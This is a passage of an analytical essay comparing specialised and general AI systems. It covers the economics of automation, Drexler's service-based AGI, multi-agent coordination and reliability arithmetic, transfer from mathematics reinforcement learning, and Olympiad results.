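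Given slow adaptation, the $50,000 in the opening example seems too low. If retraining staff and redesigning the work raised it to $1 million, the general model would still be cheaper up to 444 million calls, but many small tasks would no longer be worth automating. The cost of reorganisation therefore weakens the general model where its advantage is greatest, in the many tasks too small to justify a system of their own.

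In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limits. They could be right even though Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before. A company can buy a great deal of AI without changing how it works, and its spending does not measure how much it has gained.

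Even if the theory is right about the economy, it may not imply a long wait for general AI. Developers need revenue to train better models, and they can earn it from early users long before most organisations have adapted. Slow adoption would hold them back only if they ran out of keen customers and investors stopped funding them. Narayanan also allows for an exception, defending his framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

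### The case for choosing tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, thinks society should not leave the choice between specialised and general systems to the market. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers any two of these manageable, but argues that people could not control a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts. Companies pursue AGI anyway because replacing workers could earn them a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and governments fear falling behind rivals.

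Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties. AlphaFold qualifies because it is neither general nor autonomous. He argues that such tools could provide most of what people hope to get from AI, including better medicine and faster science. A specialised tool also has fewer ways to go wrong, so testers can examine it more thoroughly.

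To bring this about, he proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable, even if they had not been careless, for harm from systems that combine the three properties. He would protect the makers of more limited tools. By the same arithmetic as in the insurance example, if liability added one cent to the cost of each call to a general model, the break-even point would fall from 550 million calls to about 260 million. Most tasks would still involve fewer calls than that, so the proposal would need much heavier liability or would have to rely mainly on the limits on computing power.

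Aguirre's distinction differs from the one between specialised and general systems. A broad, highly capable model that only answers questions could be a tool in his sense, because it lacks autonomy. But customers are now paying for autonomy. Claude Code earns more than a chatbot because it can work through a long task by itself, and a version that stopped for approval at every step would save users much less time.

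Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to keep control of AI, but they oppose drastic restrictions. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, measures meant to stop superintelligence would make matters worse, for instance by increasing inequality. Aguirre answers that waiting for proof could mean waiting until control is lost. The two sides disagree mainly about how much warning there would be.

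Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, an idea close to Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of bounded services. Combining tools makes Aguirre's policy harder to enforce, because a regulator could approve a hundred separate tools, none of them general, and a customer could then connect them into a system that can do most of the tasks an AGI could.

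## Can specialised systems be combined into a general one?

The idea that connected tools could do most of what an AGI could predates today's language-model agents. Drexler (2019) developed it in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He calls each specialised system a service because it performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or recognising faces. Developing new services (in effect, automated AI research) is also a service, so when no existing service can handle a request, the collection can build one that can. This would make the collection general even though each service in it is specialised.

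Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover more of it. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. A second, slower layer of systems can learn these tasks from data, but the first user to need one has to wait and pay for the training. A third layer, slower and more expensive still, searches for new network designs and training methods. He argues that general intelligence requires nothing more, because it means the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of abilities.

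Drexler's model is the human organisation. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and employs different people for each. They can learn their subjects in parallel because each subject depends little on the others, and their manager needs only a small part of what each of them knows. Drexler expects the same division of labour to suit machines, even those without human limits on memory and attention.

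Companies combine the work of specialists, but each of those specialists is a general intelligence. An accountant who gets a chemist's order by mistake can notice the error and send it on, and can ask for an explanation when instructions make no sense. A program that only recognises faces can do none of this. Human organisations are therefore good evidence that specialists with common sense can work together, but much weaker evidence that specialists without it can.

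### From a request to an answer

Suppose an investor asks for a report on a company's finances. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, use this example to show how several AI agents could handle a request that none of them could handle alone. With a checking stage added, it has four stages:

1. **Splitting.** Agent A, the coordinator, divides the request into finding documents, extracting figures and analysing trends.
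2. **Assigning.** A gives the search to agent B, which can look up news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and income. Agent D, which can run code, does the analysis.
3. **Checking.** A tests the results against something independent, for instance whether four quarters of revenue add up to the annual figure.
4. **Joining.** A combines the results into one report.

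With three agents to choose from, assigning is easy. With millions of services, the coordinator needs a way to search them. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service by a vector, a list of numbers, so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. If all vectors have length 1, a common measure of closeness is

$$\text{similarity}(q, s) = \sum_i q_i s_i$$

where $q$ is the task and $s$ the service. Suppose the three numbers stand for law, translation and images, and the task is to translate a contract, at (0.6, 0.8, 0). A translation service at (0, 1, 0) scores 0.8, a service that summarises contracts at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.6, and an X-ray reader at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. Real systems learn their vectors from data and use tens to thousands of numbers. The retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products this way, on a scale of billions, when Drexler wrote. A shopper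 can ignore a poor match, though, whereas an investor may never learn that the coordinator picked a translator with no knowledge of law.

Errors can enter at any stage. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) measures separately how often a language model splits a problem correctly, solves the smallest parts and merges the results. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, a problem with $n$ parts succeeds with probability

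$$P = \phi_d \, \phi_u^{\,n} \, \phi_m$$

where $\phi_d$, $\phi_u$ and $\phi_m$ are the success rates for splitting, for each part and for merging. At 95 per cent for splitting and merging and 98 per cent for each of ten parts, that comes to 74 per cent. In the experiments, mistakes in the parts often did carry over into the final answer. Sometimes the model corrected them while merging, because it could use the original problem as well as the partial results. A coordinator that can do this must be able to solve much of the problem itself.

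### Networks of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues call a network that is general only as a whole a "patchwork AGI". Nobody would need to design it. Companies would build agents for their own purposes, choosing cheap specialised ones where those were good enough, and the agents would find and use one another through shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Because the skills would already be there, a better coordinator could make the network general quite suddenly, and it might be nobody's job to notice. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide enough range of problems that none of their members can solve. The network could also include people, if it hired them for narrow jobs such as laboratory work but set its own goals.

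They wrote in 2025, when most models could not finish software tasks that take an expert three hours. The best models can now finish far longer tasks, so there is less need to build a general worker by combining less capable ones. In the investor's example, B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and developers now commonly give one general model a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code.

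Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a "system of systems" that combines a general model with memory, document retrieval, tools, coordinating software, and arrangements for audit and insurance. They expect that as models become more alike, developers will compete more on how well they combine these components. Adding components could help with specific weaknesses, such as using a database to make up for a model's poor long-term memory, but the model would still have to decide what to save and when to look it up. Fletcher and Khan present this route to general AI as a set of hypotheses, which they do not test. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as one piece of evidence. It shows that large numbers of agents can exchange messages, but not that they can do more together than alone.

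Genewein and colleagues also describe a route from AGI to ASI through groups of agents, such as fully automated companies. They assume that the members are already general, whereas a combination of specialised systems would have to produce that generality. They add that the members of today's groups are often only superficially specialised, since they are usually one general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain more from working in parallel than from having different skills.

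Some experimental evidence suggests that good coordination helps. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to coordinate web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and large general models. The training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools. The coordinator scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1 per cent for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. Training mattered a great deal. An untrained small model passed most of the work to GPT-5, and GPT-5, when used as the coordinator, passed most of it to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini.

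GPT-5 was also one of the coordinator's tools. On a separate test of using software functions, the coordinator called GPT-5 in about 40 per cent of steps. The experiment therefore shows that a well-run collection can slightly outperform the general model inside it for less money. It does not show how the collection would perform without any general model, but the results would probably be much worse.

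### Twenty steps in a row

Long jobs are hard for any combination of systems. If a job has twenty steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

For a twenty-step job to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time. Missing services reduce the success rate even more. If no service can handle 5 per cent of steps, only $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent, of twenty-step jobs have a service for every step. With both unreliable steps and missing services, 24 per cent of jobs succeed.

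Checking can repair much of the first problem. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends each error it catches back for another attempt. With unlimited attempts, a step with success rate $p$ and a checker that catches a share $c$ of errors ends correctly with probability

$$p' = \frac{p}{1 - c(1-p)}$$

In this example, that figure is 99.8 per cent, and the job succeeds 96 per cent of the time instead of 67. A single retry is enough to raise the job's success rate to 95 per cent, and further retries hardly help because the remaining failures are mostly errors that the checker missed.

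Where no checker exists, the system can ask the same question several times and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead. If the model only ever gives the right answer, with probability $p$, or one particular wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

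Requiring a lead of two votes raises the twenty-step job's chance of success to 99 per cent and takes about twice as many calls. Even if each step fails one time in ten, requiring a lead of seven votes gives a million-step job an 81 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

The same formula shows when voting fails. If the model gets a step right only 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 23 per cent. *LEAD* (2026) reports this kind of failure in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two groups of counters along a line. Voting works well in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, because every step is about equally easy. Checkers Jumping has a few hard steps on which the model keeps making the same mistake, so extra votes only reinforce the mistake. The method in *LEAD* did better by combining evidence from several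 steps, but it still depended on the model having useful evidence to combine.

Most office work is more like the second puzzle, with a few hard decisions among many routine ones. It is also harder to check, as with document review. A program that checks the translation of a contract may need as much legal knowledge as the translator.

Voting and retrying cannot help when no existing service can do a step. Drexler proposes building the missing service. If the collection could do this for four in five of the uncovered steps, the uncovered share would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and 82 per cent of twenty-step jobs would have every step covered, though many would have to wait for a new service to be built.

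The figures also depend on how the gaps are spread. If 5 per cent of steps are gaps, a twenty-step job contains one on average. But if the gaps come five to a job, they affect only a fifth of jobs, and the collection can finish the other 80 per cent. It would then be excellent at some kinds of work and unable to finish others, so its abilities would still be uneven, on a larger scale.

A developer could instead use a general model for every step that has no matching specialised system. This would fill most gaps at once, and it is roughly how current agents work. But the collection's generality would then come from the general model, and the specialised systems would add speed, lower cost or superhuman skill at particular steps.

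### Several agents or one, on the same budget

Five agents that talk for two rounds call the model about ten times, so comparing them with a single call does not separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of extra computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports experiments by Choi and colleagues in which a single model's answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. A simple majority vote among the agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time and used less computing than the debate.

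Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found a similar pattern. On average, groups of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that had several attempts or a similar budget.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of agent group on questions that required connecting several facts. All had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four language models and two sets of questions.

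| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Independent answers, with a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

The groups' lead at 100 tokens means little, because that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent outperformed every group, and at 10,000 it did about as well as the best three groups.

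Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in view, and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. Then

$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. The theorem says what is possible for an ideal reader, and real models lose track of long or confusing material. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random text, workers in sequence did better than the single agent.

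Both sets of results concern agents with the same abilities and information, so they measure the drawbacks of dividing the work but leave out most of the benefits specialists could add. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that such agents cannot gain new information about the answer by talking to each other, and that they need to start with different evidence. A language model connected to AlphaFold meets this condition, because AlphaFold's prediction can contain information that the language model could not have worked out.

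In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents with tools on longer tasks, using 260 combinations of model, task and design with the same amount of computing. The best result was an 80.8 per cent improvement in financial analysis, enough to raise a score of 30 to 54. The worst was a 70 per cent decline in planning within a game. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do separately, whereas each move in a plan depends on the moves before it. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work.

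Adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent already succeeded at more than 45 per cent of a task. If that pattern holds, fewer tasks will benefit from multiple agents as models improve.

Groups of small models can still be faster than one large model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that such groups were about as accurate as much larger single models. A group built on a model with 8 billion parameters took 7.9 seconds to answer, while a single model four times the size took 32.9 seconds, partly because each agent in the group had less text to read. Buyers who need fast answers therefore have a reason to use groups even when one large model would work equally well.

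### Objections and replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", the belief that any success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and named common sense as the recurring obstacle. If the remaining gaps all required common sense, then by this argument a thousand more services would not bring the collection closer to generality.

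To test this, somebody could choose new jobs after the developers had finished their services and count the steps that no service covered. If doubling the number of services halved the gaps each time, the share of twenty-step jobs without a gap would rise from 36 per cent to 60 and then 78. If the remaining gaps were of a different kind, the share would stay near 36 per cent. Language models have since acquired much of what looked like common sense in 2021, which weakens Mitchell's argument as a case against AI in general. But they acquired it through broad training, and nobody has produced it by accumulating narrow programs.

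Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew a related distinction in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In a task-based approach, developers train a system for each task. In a generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and can then do others with little or no further training. Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful. He doubted that developers could use it to train an AI chief executive, because the job is so varied and its results take so long to appear that nobody could collect enough examples.

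Defenders of specialised services can point out that an executive's work also divides into parts, such as forecasting, budgeting and hiring. But somebody still has to decide which part to prioritise, and no service does that by default. Results since 2020 have mostly favoured the generalisation-based approach. For example, GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT, a model built for finance.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different case for integration in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent that acts on its own doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so its owner gains an advantage over competitors who use tools. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time. A collection of separately trained services has trouble learning this way. When a twenty-step job fails, it may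 be unclear which service was at fault, and each may have done what its developers trained it to do.

Drexler replies that a single system doing varied work would have to reproduce the same division of labour internally, where nobody could inspect it. Engineers can test separate services individually and replace those that fail. He cites a translation model that does divide work internally. One component sends each piece of text to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which became specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. But the experts and the component that chose them learned together as parts of one model, so the example is better evidence for specialisation than for separate services.

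The coordinator that Su and colleagues trained leaves the specialised models as they are, so engineers can still test and replace them, but it learns from whether the whole job succeeded. They varied the available tools and prices during training, and it coped well with tools it had not used before. To handle every kind of request, it would also need to split up and check work unlike anything in its training. It could do this only if the skill it gained on familiar jobs carried over.

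## Does superhuman skill at one task carry over to others?

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same method, but it did not use what it learned from one game to play the others. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers each time. They used the same learning algorithm, the same network design and almost the same settings for all three.

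The network takes a position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, along with a predicted result $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search through likely continuations then produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends with the actual result $z$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

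$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search found. The third stops the parameters from growing too large. The same formula works for other games with clear rules and a definite result, because nothing in it is specific to chess.

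| Game | Training time to overtake a leading program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating practice games.

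*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Its input and output layers, which people design by hand for each game, do not fit a Go board. Researchers could still test whether some skill carries over by keeping the middle layers of the chess network, replacing the outer ones and training the result on shogi. If it overtook Elmo in fewer than the 110,000 training steps that a fresh network needed, the chess training would have helped. Silver and colleagues report no such test.

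### Training a language model only on mathematics

Transfer is easier to measure in a general model, because it can attempt every task both before and after training. If $S_B$ is its score on task B, the transfer from training on task A is

$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(\text{after training on } A) - S_B(\text{before})$$

A negative result means that the training made the model worse at B, which researchers call forgetting.

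Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter language model trained on text but not yet trained as an assistant. They trained two copies on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions written by a larger model, while the other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

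The second copy learned by a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. If answer $k$ earns reward $r_k$, its weight in training is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, earning 1 each, while the others earn 0. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

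Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy that learned by imitation did worse on six of the eight other tests, with its score for following instructions falling from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent. The copy that learned by reward improved on all eight.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reward-based training on the same problems with the same Qwen model and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained as an assistant. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points.

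| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
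| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Mathematics training improved Qwen's results in programming and science in both studies. Qwen also followed instructions better and invented fewer facts in the first study, but did worse on both in the second. Gemma gained little in mathematics and did worse on most other tests. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma's score for using software tools rose from 43.3 to 52.6 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 30.9 to 22.7. *GCPO* (2026) also reports large losses in tool use after mathematics training. On one safety test, Qwen's accuracy at refusing harmful requests fell from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent.

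The largest gain in the table, 54.7 points on the planning test, probably overstates how much the model's planning improved. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7 per cent on this test in one study and 54.3 in the other. After training, it scored 65.4 and 66.1 respectively. The two teams must have tested the untrained model differently, and one set-up may have rejected sensible answers because they were in an unexpected form. If so, most of the gain came from learning how to present an answer.

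*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this reading, finding that short training mainly teaches a model to format its answers. But in *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, sorted its mistakes by cause, and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 8.2 points, 7.0 from fewer reasoning errors and 1.2 from better formatting. The same training raised its score on a simple programming test from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, although the problems included almost no programming, but did not change its score in graduate-level science.

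### Which tasks benefit?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 openly available models that had been trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its earlier version. On average, the models improved by 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points across the other fields. It improved at programming but got worse at questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

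The researchers conclude that gains spread between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may depend on how to interpret an ambiguous document. But the copy of the model trained on general knowledge got better at mathematics and worse at general knowledge, so similarity cannot fully explain the results.

Hu and colleagues may have seen less transfer than Huan and colleagues because the two groups started from different models. Hu's small model had already learned step-by-step reasoning by imitating a stronger one, and Gemma had already learned to act as an assistant. Qwen3-14B-Base had learned neither, so mathematics training may have taught it general habits that the other two already had, such as working through a question before answering. However, a Llama model with assistant training gained 6.5 points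 in mathematics and still gained 1.4 elsewhere, which doesn't fit this explanation.

Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other subjects widened as training continued. If larger models behave the same way, gains from the long training needed to reach a superhuman level would carry over to other subjects less than gains from the first few hundred steps do. None of the models in these experiments was close to superhuman, and the companies that train the strongest models have not published comparable tests.

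Mathematics may not be the best subject for transfer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on 1,000 questions from one field at a time. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy at predicting a program's behaviour by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models had already been trained on so much text containing mathematics and code that more training only improved skills they already had.

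Cheng and colleagues offer a mechanism that could produce both gains and losses. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that on some new type of question the model chooses strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Mathematics training has rewarded A and B equally, but never C. If the new questions look enough like the training problems, C eventually disappears and the others divide its share in proportion:

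$$P(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.625, \qquad P(B) = \frac{0.3}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.375$$

If only A works on the new questions, the model's success rate rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, assuming it carries out the strategy correctly. If only C works, the rate falls from 20 per cent to zero. The model has learned nothing new in either case. The theory is simplified, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' comparison of answers to 240 questions, in which the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24.

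### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad lets researchers compare specialised systems with general models on the same kind of task. Contestants, who are still at school, attempt three problems in each of two sessions lasting four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which had learned from a large collection of computer-generated geometry problems, handled geometry, and AlphaProof handled the rest. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It treats a proof as a game in which each move is a step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems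 written in ordinary language. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

After experts translated the six Olympiad problems into formal language by hand, the systems solved four of them, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

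A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used a general model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of thought at once. Google had trained it further on proofs and multi-step problems, and given it good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI disclosed less about its experimental model. Alexander Wei, who led the work, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, rather than a contest-specific method.

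| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 (silver) | 35 of 42 (gold) | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | up to three days for a problem | contest limits | contest limits |
| Form of the problems | Lean and a formal geometry language | ordinary language | ordinary language |
| Who marked the proofs | two mathematicians | Olympiad officials | three former medallists |

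Within a year, general models had therefore overtaken specialised systems at the specialised systems' own task, without anyone translating the problems. The 2024 systems missed gold by only one point, and the two years had different problems, so the difference in points is less impressive than the difference in medals. The companies did not publish how much computing the general models used, so these models may have finished faster because they ran on more hardware in parallel.

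Breadth alone was not enough for gold, and the winning models also had extra training, extra computing or both. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only about 13 points. The case does not show that skill at mathematics carries over to other subjects, because neither company published scores on other tasks from before and after the extra training. AlphaZero's method clearly did carry over from board games to proofs, once Lean could check definitively whether a proof was correct.

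Neither general model was superhuman at the contest. Both failed the sixth problem, and five contestants had perfect scores.

### Do abilities rise together?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models and found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in their scores. The main one is close to an average of all the tests, and the next separates out mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten well-known tests.

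These results resemble the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores, but they do not show that improving one ability improves the rest, because the studies compare different models, which differ in many ways at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A company that builds a bigger model usually also gives it more text on every subject, so its scores in history and chemistry rise together even if learning one subject does not help with the other.

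A small calculation shows how far this can go. Let a model's scores in mathematics and law be

$$M = G + a, \qquad L = G + b$$

where $G$ depends on the model's size, and $a$ and $b$ on separate training in each subject. If the three are independent, the correlation between the scores across many models is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

provided $a$ and $b$ vary equally. If $G$ has a variance of 3 and the others 1 each, the correlation is 0.75. Yet training one model further in mathematics raises only $a$, so its score in law does not move at all.

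*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) asks in its subtitle whether the general factor it reports indicates intelligence or achievement. Similarly, a student who does well in every exam may have a general talent or may have studied every subject, and the marks alone can't show which. Experiments that train a model on one task can help separate the two explanations, and so far they show much weaker links between tasks than the correlations between test scores do.

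The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to track progress, builds the idea of a single dimension into its formula. Anson Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

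A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fits all the capability and difficulty values at once, so it can compare models that took different tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The index is useful for measuring the pace of progress after old tests have become too easy. But a rising index cannot show that abilities rise together, because Epoch builds that assumption into the formula. A model that improved enormously, but only in mathematics, would also get a higher index.

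The fit is good but not perfect. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", on which Anthropic's models stood out for doing well at long tasks with tools and less well at mathematics and vision. All these studies also cover only general models, not narrow systems such as chess engines, which would score zero on nearly every test. The factor therefore describes differences among systems that were already broad.

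### Breadth came first

Developers of general models first train them on an enormous amount of text, which gives them some ability in nearly every subject, and then use reinforcement learning to raise a few abilities much further. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with superhuman skill at a game and never developed broader abilities.

The order matters because reinforcement learning has to start from answers that are at least sometimes right. Yang and colleagues could not use the base version of a small Llama model because it gave no correct answers in several fields, so every weight in training would have been zero. They used a version already trained as an assistant instead. A chess engine has a more extreme version of this problem, since it cannot answer questions about law or medicine at all.

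Much of what reinforcement learning appears to teach is already in the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. Cheng and colleagues found that training doubled Qwen's first-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME problems, from 16 to 33 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained one solved 25.

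Training can also add something new. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the untrained Qwen model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent after mathematics training, and to 67 per cent when the training included programming. In the study of strategies, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that the untrained model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, though it might have done so with more attempts. In the study of 29 problems, longer training also produced a modest but real improvement in reasoning. Developers may be able to produce very high skill at particular tasks this way, but the models they start from already have the breadth that a specialised system lacks.

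### Why the peaks are in mathematics and programming

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Yang and colleagues say this is why it has concentrated on mathematics and programming, and AlphaProof's success with formal proofs fits this explanation.

However, automatic checking isn't enough to guarantee a large improvement. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of six fields, including tables and logic puzzles. Its score on one set of questions about tables rose from 13.7 to 56.5 per cent, but its score on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles rose only from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, even though a computer can mark both. The model began with some ability to read tables and almost none to solve the puzzles, so it had far fewer successes to learn from on the puzzles.

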